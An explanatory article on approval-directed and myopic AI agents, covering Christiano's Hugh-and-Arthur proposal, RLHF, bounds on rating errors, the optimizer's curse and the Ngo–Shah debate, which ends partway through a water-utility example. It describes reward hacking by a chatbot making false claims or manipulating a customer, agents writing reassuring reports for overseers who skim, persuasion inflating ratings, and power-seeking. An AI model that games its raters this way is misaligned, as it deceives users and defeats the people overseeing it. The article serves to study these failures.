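# How Human Foresight Limits AI Agents That Act on Predicted Approval

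## What approval-directed and myopic agents are

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that predicts how a human evaluator would rate each available action, then takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Approval means the evaluator's rating of an action, given before anyone knows its consequences. The agent does not search for the action with the best results. If its actions serve a distant goal, that is because the evaluator saw how they would do so and rated them accordingly. The evaluator, whom some writers call the "overseer" or "rater", may be one person or a group.

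This kind of rating is partly a forecast, and people often forecast badly. An agent built this way therefore inherits the evaluator's mistakes about the future along with their good judgment.

### Christiano's procedure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents in 2014 using the example of a human, Hugh, and a machine, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating, so Hugh doesn't have to be present. In the simplest version, Arthur asks a built-in question-answering system what score between 0 and 1 Hugh would give each action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Christiano later described a version that engineers could train with existing methods. In this version, the agent usually acts without review, but it sends a small random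 share of its actions to a human, who scores them from −1 to 1. Training pushes the agent toward actions that would score well if reviewed.

Christiano advised Hugh to rate one action higher than another if he expects it to have better consequences. This requires foresight, because Hugh has to predict what each action will lead to as well as decide how much he would like the result.

A goal-directed agent, by contrast, searches for actions that bring about a result. If its goal is to win at chess, it looks for winning moves, whether or not any human can see why they win. Arthur instead plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. If Hugh would dismiss a sacrifice that wins twelve moves later, Arthur doesn't play it, even if Arthur has worked out the win. Christiano concluded that the less capable of the two limits the quality of the decisions, since Arthur acts only on what looks good to both.

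That cap depends on Hugh's ability to judge a move when someone shows it to him, which may well exceed his ability to find it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this point in *MONA*. If the approval for each move correctly states how well an expert would do by playing on from the resulting position, an agent that always picks the best-rated move does at least as well as the expert. This is because the agent compares every available move, each followed by expert play, and the expert's own choice is among them. So Arthur could beat Hugh at chess, but he cannot play a move whose point Hugh would miss even after being shown it. Farquhar and colleagues give a real example of such a move from Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant.

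### Rewards, horizons and approval

Arthur chooses actions by predicting approval, but many AI agents learn their behavior through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. One run from start to finish is called an episode. The agent's learned behavior depends heavily on which rewards count toward which action.

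Take a shop's chatbot that helps a customer choose a television. On its first turn it can recommend a set at once, or it can ask what the customer likes to watch. The customer scores each turn on the spot, and gives the quick recommendation 0.6 and the question, which slows things down, 0.3. A month later the customer scores the purchase: 0.2 if the chatbot recommended at once, 0.9 if it asked first. (The numbers are invented.)

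Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it in the episode, often shrinking later rewards by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. With no discounting (γ = 1), asking the question gets more credit, so the chatbot learns to ask even if nobody understands why asking works.

Myopic optimization credits an action only with the reward for that step, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0. The chatbot then learns to recommend immediately. A greedy agent applies the same rule when it chooses an action, taking whichever scores best now without searching over later steps.

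A myopic agent can still take later consequences into account if its reward reflects them. Non-myopic approval is a rating of a single step that includes the evaluator's forecast of its later usefulness. In the notation of Farquhar and colleagues, the agent maximizes r<sup>I</sup> + r<sup>A</sup>, where r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is the evaluator's estimate of how much the step improves later prospects. The evaluator will steer the chatbot toward asking its question if they know enough about television purchases to see that the question matters, and away from asking it otherwise.

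| What training counts | Recommend at once | Ask first | The chatbot learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later reward (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | ask |
| This step only (myopic) | 0.6 | 0.3 | recommend |
| This step plus a good forecast | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | ask |
| This step plus a poor forecast | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | recommend |

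The training doesn't correct the poor forecast, because it never uses the score from a month later. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) makes the necessary assumption explicit. Its theory assumes that the user knows the environment well enough that maximizing approval at each step also maximizes the long-run return. Whether people can meet that standard is an empirical question that the paper's experiments didn't test, because a neural network already trained on the true rewards supplied the approval.

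One remedy is to let the evaluator wait until after a real or simulated outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this hindsight feedback, and calls feedback given before the evaluator sees the outcome foresight feedback. The paper also uses a shopping chatbot, whose customer wanted a television with 8K resolution when none of the three sets on offer had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while one trained with hindsight feedback said that none did. A customer who rates the chat as it ends may be delighted with the false answer, but not after seeing what the set can do. Foresight feedback depends on what the customer believes after the conversation, which the chatbot helped to shape, whereas the outcome used in hindsight feedback comes from a source that the chatbot's words do not affect.

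A rating's outcome dependence is how much it relies on observed outcomes rather than forecasts. At one end of the range, as Farquhar and colleagues describe it, the evaluator only imagines how the task would continue and approves of steps that would help. At the other end, the evaluator lets the whole episode play out and adds up the rewards, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano pointed out that no one can train an agent through episodes that last forty years, so someone has to forecast consequences that far off.

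Even where waiting is possible, reward hacking is another reason not to wait. Reward hacking means getting high reward through behavior the designer did not want. The false claim about 8K is single-step reward hacking, since one bad reply is enough. Multi-step reward hacking needs several actions that work only together. For example, the chatbot might first persuade the customer to judge every set by a short checklist, and then recommend a poor set that passes. The first step gains nothing by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still reinforce it because it makes the sale possible, whereas myopic optimization gives that step no credit for the later sale.

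### How chatbot training resembles this design

Developers have trained many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method close to Arthur's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a three-part system. People compare replies and pick the one they prefer. A separate reward model, which corresponds to Arthur's estimate of Hugh, learns from those choices to predict which replies people will like. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

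In the single-turn form of this training, the chatbot writes one reply to an existing conversation and the reward model scores only that reply, so nothing later in the conversation counts. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) observes that this sets the discount factor to 0 in a task that plainly runs over many turns. The paper also explains how this apparent mistake could be correct. It argues that people who compare two stretches of behavior judge how far each falls short of the best possible course, rather than just adding up the reward so far.

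Their example is two walkers on a grid who lose one point for every step. Both have taken two steps, so both have a score of −2. But one has walked toward the goal and the other away from it, and the second walker will lose four points in all to the detour. Most people would prefer the first walker despite the equal scores, because they can see what comes next. If raters judge chatbot replies in the same way, single-turn RLHF is already myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, whether or not its designers thought of it that way.

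How much raters actually look ahead is less certain. Liang and colleagues say that RLHF relies mostly on immediate assessments of isolated interactions, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) treats it as known that chatbots trained on next-turn rewards favor the immediate turn over the conversation as a whole. Ratings with little foresight would produce this bias, but so would a reward model that failed to learn the foresight in the ratings.

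The resemblance has other limits. Arthur compares candidate actions at the moment of choice, whereas a trained chatbot acts on tendencies it learned in training, which may not match what the reward model would pick. Hugh has hours to think, but few people who rate chatbot replies can take that long. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) notes that the reward model learns only which of two replies people prefer, not how good either is. Finally, the training is myopic only from one reply to the next. Within a reply, the survey explains, each action can be a single token (a word or a fragment of one), and training can credit an early token with reward that arrives later. A chatbot can therefore learn to build up to a persuasive last sentence even when it learns nothing about the next turn.

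Some recent training moves further away from Arthur. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an audio model on both single prompts and dialogues of several turns, although preference comparisons remained the main reward. In the 2026 study of evolving penalties, some training had the chatbot write up to four replies to a simulated patient. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training in which the signal can be an outcome, such as a resolved complaint or a purchase. The chatbot depends less on anyone's foresight as such outcomes count for more.

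### What an evaluator can get wrong

An evaluator may miss something that is already wrong with an action. In Christiano's example, someone copies a drawing from an existing picture. The copyist needs only that one picture, but a judge would have to check the drawing against every existing picture to be sure it is original. This discussion instead concerns failures of foresight, where nothing is wrong with the action itself but the evaluator does not foresee that it will turn out badly. Suppose the chatbot recommends an 8K television at twice the price of the others, every word of the recommendation is true, and a careful rater approves. Within a few months the family is watching nearly everything on phones and regrets the expense. Closer inspection of the reply would not have revealed this problem.

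In practice, the two errors often occur together. A rater who believes the false claim about 8K has overlooked a present fault, and so also expects a happy customer. Because hindsight feedback exposes both errors, the fact that it improves an agent does not by itself prove that forecasting was the weak point.

Researchers measure the discrimination and calibration of forecasts separately, and a forecast can be good in one but bad in the other. Discrimination is how well ratings order options from better to worse. If an evaluator ranks three televisions A, B, C and a month's use shows the order should be B, A, C, the evaluator has ordered two of the three pairs correctly. Calibration is how well the stated size or probability of an effect matches what happens. If an evaluator gives each of fifty purchases an 80 percent chance of satisfying the buyer and only thirty (60 percent) do, the evaluator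 is overconfident.

Validity is the correlation between a judgment and the outcome it is meant to predict, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. If five recommendations get ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the buyers' scores a month later are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the validity is 0.9, which is very high, but an agent that takes the top-rated option still gets the second-best one.

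For such an agent, discrimination among the leading options matters most. Suppose an evaluator predicts success rates of 90, 80 and 70 percent for three purchases when the real rates are 30, 20 and 10. The evaluator is badly miscalibrated, but the agent still picks the best of the three. It goes wrong once buying nothing is also an option. Uesato and colleagues assume only that approval ranks actions correctly, but Christiano showed that a correct ranking can be insufficient when the agent is unsure what the evaluator knows. In his example, the agent, Arthur, comes to a bridge that he thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and he believes that the evaluator, Hugh, knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has a 99 percent chance of the top rating, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Ratings that showed how much worse a collapse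 is than a detour could have prevented this.

An agent that relies on people's foresight will pass over good plans whose value those people cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it also has little reason to learn harmful plans that people cannot recognize as harmful. How much does human foresight limit such an agent, and is that limit a drawback, a safeguard or both?

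## How errors in predicted value carry over to a greedy agent

If an evaluator's forecasts are never off by more than a fixed amount, there is an easily calculated limit on how much a greedy agent can lose by relying on them. This limit depends on several assumptions, some of which don't hold for human evaluators.

### What a rating error costs

Let Q be the true long-run value of an action: the total reward that follows if the agent takes the action and then does as well as possible. Suppose that approval always lies within e of Q. The agent takes action b, which has the highest approval, although action a is really the best. Then

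Q(a) − e ≤ approval of a ≤ approval of b ≤ Q(b) + e,

so Q(a) − Q(b) is at most 2e. With e = 0.1, an action worth 0.80 might get a rating of 0.70, while an action worth 0.61 gets 0.71. The agent takes the second and loses 0.19. It can't lose more than 0.20, because errors of 0.1 cannot reverse the order of two actions that lie further apart than that.

Over a longer task, the losses add up. The performance difference lemma, which *Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) proves in a version for average reward, expresses the gap between two ways of acting as a sum over single steps. At each step, the agent's shortfall is the value its action gives up compared with the best action in that situation. The expected sum of these shortfalls over the task equals the gap between the agent's expected total reward and the best possible expected total. This is because each shortfall lowers the total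 the agent can still reach, and at the end of the task that total is what the agent has earned.

Since each shortfall is at most 2e, the agent loses at most 2eT over T steps. With a discount factor γ, each step's shortfall is weighted by γ times the previous step's weight, so the total loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ). *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) proves this limit for agents that act greedily on estimated values. If e = 0.05, the agent loses at most 2 points over 20 steps without discounting, or over any number of steps with γ = 0.95.

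The loss can approach 2eT only if errors favor the worse option at every step, as when an evaluator always undervalues preparation. Random errors cause much smaller losses. If two options get independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the average loss per step never exceeds about 0.24σ, because the evaluator seldom mixes up options whose values are far apart, and mixing up options of similar value loses little.

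People's error e also probably grows with the length of the task, because a longer task leaves more to misjudge. Suppose each step can earn up to one point, and the evaluator's error can reach 1 percent of the points still available. Over 10 steps, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.01 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 1.1 of 10 points. Over 100 steps, the bound is 101 points, which guarantees nothing because only 100 points are available.

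No one can measure e directly either, because that would require knowing the optimal values. Singh and Yee suggest instead comparing each estimate with the immediate reward plus the discounted best estimate one step later. If the two never differ by more than δ, then e is at most δ/(1 − γ). This check could expose some failures of foresight before a task ends. For example, if an evaluator rates a step excellent, the step goes as expected, and the evaluator then sees no good way to continue, at least one of those ratings was wrong. But the limit is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the ratings could still be off by up to 0.2.

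An agent can also fail completely while losing little value, as Singh and Yee warn. Suppose the only reward is 1 point for reaching a goal 50 steps away, and γ = 0.9. At the start, the goal is worth 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.005, so an agent that never reaches it loses only that much value.

### Errors that all options share

The limit of 2e is too pessimistic when the errors are similar. If an evaluator overrates every available action by the same amount, the ratings are poorly calibrated but still rank the actions correctly, so the agent makes the same choice as it would with perfect ratings. The loss per step is at most the difference between the largest and smallest errors. If an evaluator overrates every action by 0.45 to 0.55, the agent therefore loses at most 0.10 per step, although e is 0.55. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the example of a leaderboard,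 where judges who raise every model's score equally cannot change the winner.

An error that shifts the predicted value of every available action equally doesn't change a greedy agent's choice, even if the size of the error varies between situations, because the agent compares only the actions open to it now. An agent trained to maximize total approval over an episode, by contrast, would have a reason to seek out situations in which the evaluator overrates every action.

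Calibration starts to matter when one of the options is to do nothing or to ask. If an evaluator rates a purchase at 0.9 when it is worth 0.3, and correctly rates buying nothing at 0.4, the agent makes the purchase even though buying nothing would be better. If the evaluator is too pessimistic about new actions, the agent keeps asking when it should act.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied how much better a new option should look before an agent prefers it to the status quo. The agents were language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. When the measurement errors are independent, the best rule for a single decision is to switch only if the measured gain exceeds −μσ²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a proposed change, s is the spread of those effects, and σ is the standard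 deviation of the measurement error. For example, if changes lower the true score by 2 points on average, with a spread of 2 and an error of 4, the agent should switch only if a change looks more than 8 points better.

Such a poor average is realistic. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4 to 39 percent of the proposals after the first rewrite improved on the version they would have replaced. Over whole runs, however, none of the stricter acceptance rules they tested did better than keeping whichever version scored higher, so a threshold that is right for one decision may not help over a series of decisions.

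### How the agent can beat its evaluator

A greedy agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as its evaluator when the evaluator accurately rates how the task would go if they took over. Many evaluators can make this forecast, though few can forecast how the task would go if someone continued it perfectly. The guarantee is a classic result in dynamic programming, the mathematics of choosing actions step by step, and is called policy improvement.

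The performance difference lemma expresses the agent's total lead over the evaluator as a sum of differences, one for each situation the agent reaches. Each difference is the value of the agent's action minus the value of the evaluator's own choice, assuming in both cases that the evaluator takes over afterward, though it never actually does. If the ratings are accurate, no difference is negative, because the agent could always have picked the evaluator's choice.

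Suppose the evaluator would earn 6 points on a ten-step task, and that at three steps, whichever route the agent takes, some action is worth half a point more than the evaluator's choice. With accurate ratings, the agent earns at least 7.5 points. If the ratings can be off by up to 0.05, the agent may lose up to 2 × 0.05 × 10 = 1 point, so it still earns at least 6.5. If they can be off by up to 0.1, the guarantee falls to 5.5, and the agent may do worse than the evaluator would have done alone.

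The argument assumes that the agent can take every later action that the evaluator would take. A mechanic may rightly approve of taking an engine apart because she could put it back together, but an agent without her skill would be left with an engine in pieces. The argument also assumes that the ratings stay accurate in every situation the agent reaches, including those the evaluator would never have entered and so knows little about.

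The evaluator could in principle repeat the process, rating each action on the assumption that the improved agent will choose the actions that follow. By the same argument, this should produce a further improvement. But the evaluator would have to predict the behavior of an agent that outperforms them, which is harder than predicting their own.

### Choosing the best of many options

Worst-case limits are a poor guide to typical results. Validity, the correlation between the options' ratings and their true values, is more useful. If ratings and true values are each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they follow a joint normal distribution with validity r, then an option rated z has an expected true value of rz. An agent that takes the top-rated of N options gains, on average, r times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

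| Number of options | Expected highest rating | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.59 |

The gains are in standard deviations of true value, compared with a random pick. Better ratings can replace much of the searching. Choosing the top-rated of ten options yields about as much when the ratings have a validity of 0.8 as choosing from a hundred does when the validity is 0.5. We need measurements to tell which column applies to human judges, and studies of clinical judgment provide some of them.

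The highest-rated option is usually overrated, even if the ratings are right on average, because picking the highest rating favors options with positive errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are all worth 0 and their ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest rating averages 0.85, but the chosen option is still worth 0. With 30 options, the average gap is about 2, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

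The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value. When the true values of three options are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time. When they are 3 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), which replaced disappointment figures that a simulation error had made too small.

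If all the ratings are equally noisy and the options looked equally promising beforehand, the agent still makes the best choice it can, and the curse affects only its expectations. Unequal noise can lead it to choose a worse option. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest label is 60. Someone who picks the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than they would from the box labeled 50.

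Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing, and giving noisier estimates less weight. An evaluator who did this would move their rating of a plan they barely understand toward the rating of an ordinary plan of its kind. Otherwise the agent will tend to favor plans whose consequences the evaluator can least foresee, because ratings of those plans vary most.

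### When searching harder stops helping

The gains in the table also assume normally distributed errors. An extremely high rating can come from real merit or from a huge error, and what the agent gets depends on how quickly huge errors become rare. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked this out for reward models that pick the best of N answers, where the true quality of an answer has an upper limit:

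- With normal errors, an error of 6 standard deviations is about 245 times rarer than one of 5. Merit remains the better explanation for a higher score, and a larger N keeps helping.
- With Laplace errors, which have somewhat fatter tails, each further unit makes an error rarer by the same factor. The gains level off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, very large errors are not much rarer than large ones. In one such distribution, Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, an error of 51 is only about 8 percent rarer than one of 50. A top score then reveals almost nothing about merit, and as N grows the pick becomes no better than a random one.

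If the errors are largest for the worst options, even normally distributed errors can make the chosen option worse than a random one. Ordinary accuracy figures may not reveal the problem. In one simulation of this kind, a larger N eventually did harm even though the scores had a ranking accuracy of 0.83. In public collections of AI-written answers, Gui and colleagues found few such failures, all in code generation. They did not test human forecasts, but an evaluator who knows ordinary actions well and is very wrong about a few strange ones also has heavy-tailed errors.

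A model can fit past data well and still overestimate the option it ranks highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs such a case, in which the top-ranked treatment has no effect because the search for the best treatment leads to exactly the range where the model is wrong.

An action can also influence its own rating. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a myopic agent still has an incentive to make a rater believe that an action will turn out well. Suppose replies vary independently in substance, u, and persuasiveness, p, each with a standard deviation of 1. Persuasion displaces useful content, so a reply's real value is u − p/2, but the rater scores it u + wp, where w is how strongly persuasion sways the rater. If w = 1, the validity is 0.32, and the top-rated of 100 replies is 0.79 standard deviations better than average. If w = 2, the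 validity is 0, and choosing the top-rated reply is no better than choosing at random. If w = 3, the top-rated of 100 is 0.35 standard deviations worse than average, and the top-rated of 1,000 is even worse.

### Averaging removes noise but keeps shared bias

Ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to the action, such as the rater's mood. An agent that predicts the average rating an action would get avoids this noise. More noise makes ratings less reliable, where reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that would recur if the evaluator rated the same actions again.

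Suppose single ratings have a validity of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.64. The average of very many ratings then has a validity of 0.4/√0.64 = 0.5. Choosing the best of 100 options by this average instead of by a single rating raises the expected gain from 1.00 to 1.25 standard deviations. Averaging four ratings brings the validity to 0.47. An agent can therefore choose better than the evaluator would on any one day, as long as its prediction errors do not cancel the advantage.

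Averaging ratings does not remove the errors they share. Arbuzov gives the variance of the average error of k evaluators as σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k], where σ² is the variance of one evaluator's error and ρ is the correlation between evaluators' errors. This never falls below ρσ², however large k is. If twelve evaluators were trained so similarly that their biases correlate at 0.9, together they reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their average is therefore almost as biased as one person's ratings, though it looks much steadier because its random noise falls to 0.29 of one person's.

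An agent that models only one evaluator also keeps all of that person's lasting quirks. Modeling more evaluators would remove some of these quirks, but not the failures of foresight that they all share. For example, when top Go players mistook a brilliant AlphaGo move for a blunder, averaging their opinions would still have given the move a low rating.

### The bridge, with numbers

An agent that maximizes expected approval also averages over what the evaluator might know, which is why Arthur goes onto the bridge in Christiano's *Approval directed agents*. If a detour adds one hour and a collapse is as bad as losing 1,000 hours, then on a scale where a collapse is worth 0 and a safe crossing is worth 1, the detour is worth 0.999.

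| Hugh's ratings | Action | If the bridge is sound (99%) | If it will collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| All-or-nothing | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Graded | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Graded | Detour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Arthur crosses the bridge when Hugh's ratings are all-or-nothing and takes the detour when they are graded. When the bridge is sound, Hugh's all-or-nothing rating of the detour is 0, though its true value is 0.999, so these ratings are not within a small e of the true values.

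Graded ratings help only if they are fine-grained enough. Crossing beats any detour rated below 0.99, so Arthur still takes the bridge if a rater gives the detour 0.95 because of the delay, or a 9 on a whole-number scale from 0 to 10. Pairwise comparisons, which developers use to train many chatbots, have the same weakness. If the raters know whether each bridge is sound and pick the better action, crossing wins 99 comparisons out of 100.

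Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to give the top rating to the action that was best given what Arthur knew. Crossing then earns a high rating only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. Hugh would need to understand what Arthur knew, which may be difficult. Christiano suggests using both remedies, and adds that in high-stakes settings Arthur should sometimes consult the real Hugh. A five-minute call lowers the value by less than 0.0001 on this scale. Arthur can then cross if the bridge is sound and take the detour if it isn't, for an expected value of about 0.9999, which is higher than that of either other choice.

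### Why poor forecasters may do better with a shorter horizon

An evaluator who understands the world poorly may give better ratings by ignoring distant consequences. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied the equivalent problem for a computer planner that must estimate how its environment works from limited data. They judged every plan with a discount factor of 0.99, or a horizon of about 100 steps, but let the planner choose plans using a lower discount factor.

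The upper bound on the planner's loss has two parts. The first is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which falls to zero as the planner's γ rises to 0.99. The second is the loss from using a faulty model, which grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)². That factor is 4 when γ = 0.5, 100 when γ = 0.9 and 10,000 when γ = 0.99. More data reduces only the second part, so a planner with more data can benefit from looking further ahead.

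A longer horizon also increases the number of plans that could be best. If γ = 0 and there are no ties, only the plan that always takes the highest immediate reward can be best. Near γ = 1, almost any plan can be best under some model of the environment. With so many candidates, some look good only because the model is wrong about them, much as in the optimizer's curse.

Jiang and colleagues tested this in 1,000 random environments, each with 10 situations and 2 actions. The planner learned from 5 to 50 short records of random behavior, and it did best when it looked an intermediate distance ahead. The best γ averaged no more than about 0.65, a horizon of about three steps, and it rose with the amount of data. The researchers saw the same pattern in a search program that had an accurate model but could sample only a limited number of possible futures. A medium search depth always earned the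 most reward, and the best depth increased as the program sampled more futures.

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) concluded that a short horizon may be especially useful to a planner that sees only part of the situation, as someone who reviews an agent's work usually does. The paper's analysis also implies that a short horizon makes plans only slightly worse where actions barely affect which situation comes next.

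By analogy, an evaluator who can foresee the next month but not the next year may train a better agent by rating actions on the month alone. The analogy is imperfect because the planner's errors came from small random samples, whereas a person can be consistently wrong about the near future too. The random environments also had rewards scattered throughout, with no special danger in the distant future. If the main risk of an action lies in its second year, an evaluator who ignores that year will approve the action. Under Smith and Winkler's remedy, the evaluator would trust distant forecasts less instead of ignoring them. This is safer because a well-founded warning about the second year can still lower the rating.

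## Arguments over whether limited foresight makes agents safer or weaker

Christiano saw the evaluator's limited foresight as one reason approval-directed agents would be safe. He wrote that these agents have only as much foresight as their users, and that "in some sense this is why they are robust." Critics reply that this limit would make agents much less capable and prevent less harm than it appears to.

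### Christiano's case for safety

Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh were apathetic and barely glanced at the proposals he rates, Arthur would do mediocre work but have no reason to work against him. A machine with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous, because hiding the mistake from anyone who might correct it helps the machine reach that goal. Christiano allowed one exception, in which Hugh approves of actions that conceal the problem, so people might not notice it. Hugh could do this by accident. If he skims reports and scores the reassuring ones highly, Arthur will write reassuring reports.

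Christiano also argued that these agents lock in few decisions. A goal that engineers build into a machine may turn out to be permanent, and so may a flawed method of reasoning. Hugh, however, can judge each situation as it arises, and he can approve changes to Arthur's design or even a change of evaluator. This makes design mistakes easier to reverse, but not mistaken actions. If Hugh approves a dam and later regrets it, the valley will already have been flooded. The freedom to change evaluators is also a weakness, as one reader of Christiano's essay noted, because a manipulator needs to talk Hugh into handing over the job only once.

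Christiano proposed starting with simple agents and strengthening agent and evaluator together, because he did not expect an unaided person to supervise a far more intelligent machine. An evaluator could spend days on a decision that took the agent seconds, pass it to trusted experts, or consult other approval-directed agents. This works only if evaluators can recognize which changes improve the evaluation. That is hard for distant consequences, because evaluators would have to wait ten years to confirm an adviser's claim to foresee the next decade.

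### Yudkowsky's objection

Christiano was optimistic about robustness because some predictions are easy. An agent needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they would not approve of being killed. An agent with a roughly correct picture of its user would also ask what to do and avoid manipulation, and Christiano expected this behavior to lead to good results in the end.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, disagreed. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky objected that an agent that learns to predict a person's approval may settle on a general rule, such as "this person approves of whatever maximizes expected utility", with a slightly wrong definition of utility. The rule could fit every ordinary rating, but an extreme action, even killing the user, might score highest under it, and the agent would wrongly predict that the user would approve.

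Christiano answered that any human would find this prediction comically bad, so the question is how hard it would be for an agent to notice that it is bad, or at least uncertain. Ryan Carey, another researcher, thought Christiano was right about the kinds of actions people ordinarily take, but an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action may find strange ones for which the prediction fails. This would happen if prediction errors were heavy-tailed.

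This failure doesn't depend on the evaluator's foresight, since the real Hugh would have said no at once. The agent could prevent it by asking him before taking any unusual action, if it can tell which actions are unusual.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training has serious drawbacks and no clear safety benefit. If an agent sends an email, for example, the supervisor has to rate it immediately instead of waiting for a reply that shows whether it worked. To train a Go program this way, people would have to understand the advantages of each move, which Ngo thought would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

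He also argued that the two kinds of training are mathematically equivalent. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. A designer can convert any such ratings into rewards for an agent that plans ahead:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is the best rating available at the next step. Take the shopping chatbot, with γ = 1. Given a good forecast, asking first gets a rating of 1.1 and recommending at once gets 0.7. If the best reply after asking would get 0.8, the converted reward for asking is 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3. The later reply then earns 0.8, which brings the total back to 1.1. Recommending at once ends the conversation and earns 0.7. The agent that plans ahead therefore asks first, as the myopic one does.

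Ngo concluded that both kinds of training favor the same kinds of thinking. If planning helps an agent collect distant rewards, it also helps an agent predict the ratings of a supervisor who cares about distant results. Rohin Shah, who defended myopic training, agreed that it need not produce short-sighted thinking. Alex Turner objected that even random ratings can be converted into an equivalent reward, yet nobody expects an agent that acts at random to seek power. The existence of an equivalent reward therefore does not show that ratings are as dangerous as the rewards people would actually write.

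Shah's main defense was that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behavior, while small errors in approval probably can't. In a well-known case, an agent trained on the score of a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles. A person rating each action would have disapproved of the circling. Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. Rewarding the agent for each berry encourages it to gain power, because power brings more berries. Approval does the same if the supervisor rates each action by how many berries they expect it to lead to. Shah said that the supervisor would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world. Ngo answered that a supervisor who could notice that could also penalize it with a negative reward.

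Shah and Ngo traced much of their disagreement to how people rate actions. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules. For example, most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, without first working out the consequences. Ngo thought supervising an agent that uses new strategies would require predicting outcomes. Each may be right about part of the job. A rule such as "don't deceive the customer" lets even a poor forecaster reject many dangerous actions, but it doesn't show which of two honest plans will work. An evaluator with sound rules and weak foresight might therefore train an agent that is fairly safe but not very good at its job.

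Another worry is that an agent that plans far ahead to predict approval could also use that ability for other purposes. Christiano considered a version of this, in which Arthur has an internal goal if he does a calculation because it helps him predict Hugh. Christiano suggested that approval could govern the internal steps too. Arthur would do the calculation because Hugh would approve of it, and he would not search for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would not approve of that search. Christiano accepted that this has to stop somewhere, since predicting approval itself takes calculation. A reader objected that the proposal only moves Hugh's errors down one level. Limited foresight doesn't resolve the worry, because it restricts which actions training rewards but not what the agent can work out.

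### Three ways an approved action can do harm

Suppose a town's water utility uses an approval-directed agent to manage water treatment. The manager would rate the current treatment 0.5 and a cheaper chemical 0.8, because it saves money and meets every standard she knows of. But after eighteen months, the cheaper chemical will start to dissolve lead from old pipes.

**Nobody foresees the harm.** If neither the agent nor the manager knows about the lead, the agent switches chemicals. Limited foresight does not prevent this mistake, and a goal-directed agent with the same knowledge would also make it. An agent trained on outcomes could learn to avoid the chemical, but only after lead had reached someone's water or a simulation had modeled the pipes correctly.

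Suppose the agent foresees the harm but the manager doesn't. Her rating doesn't account for the lead, so the chemical still gets 0.8 and the agent still switches to it. The manager's limited foresight causes the harm in this case, since an agent whose goal was to protect residents' health would have refused to switch.

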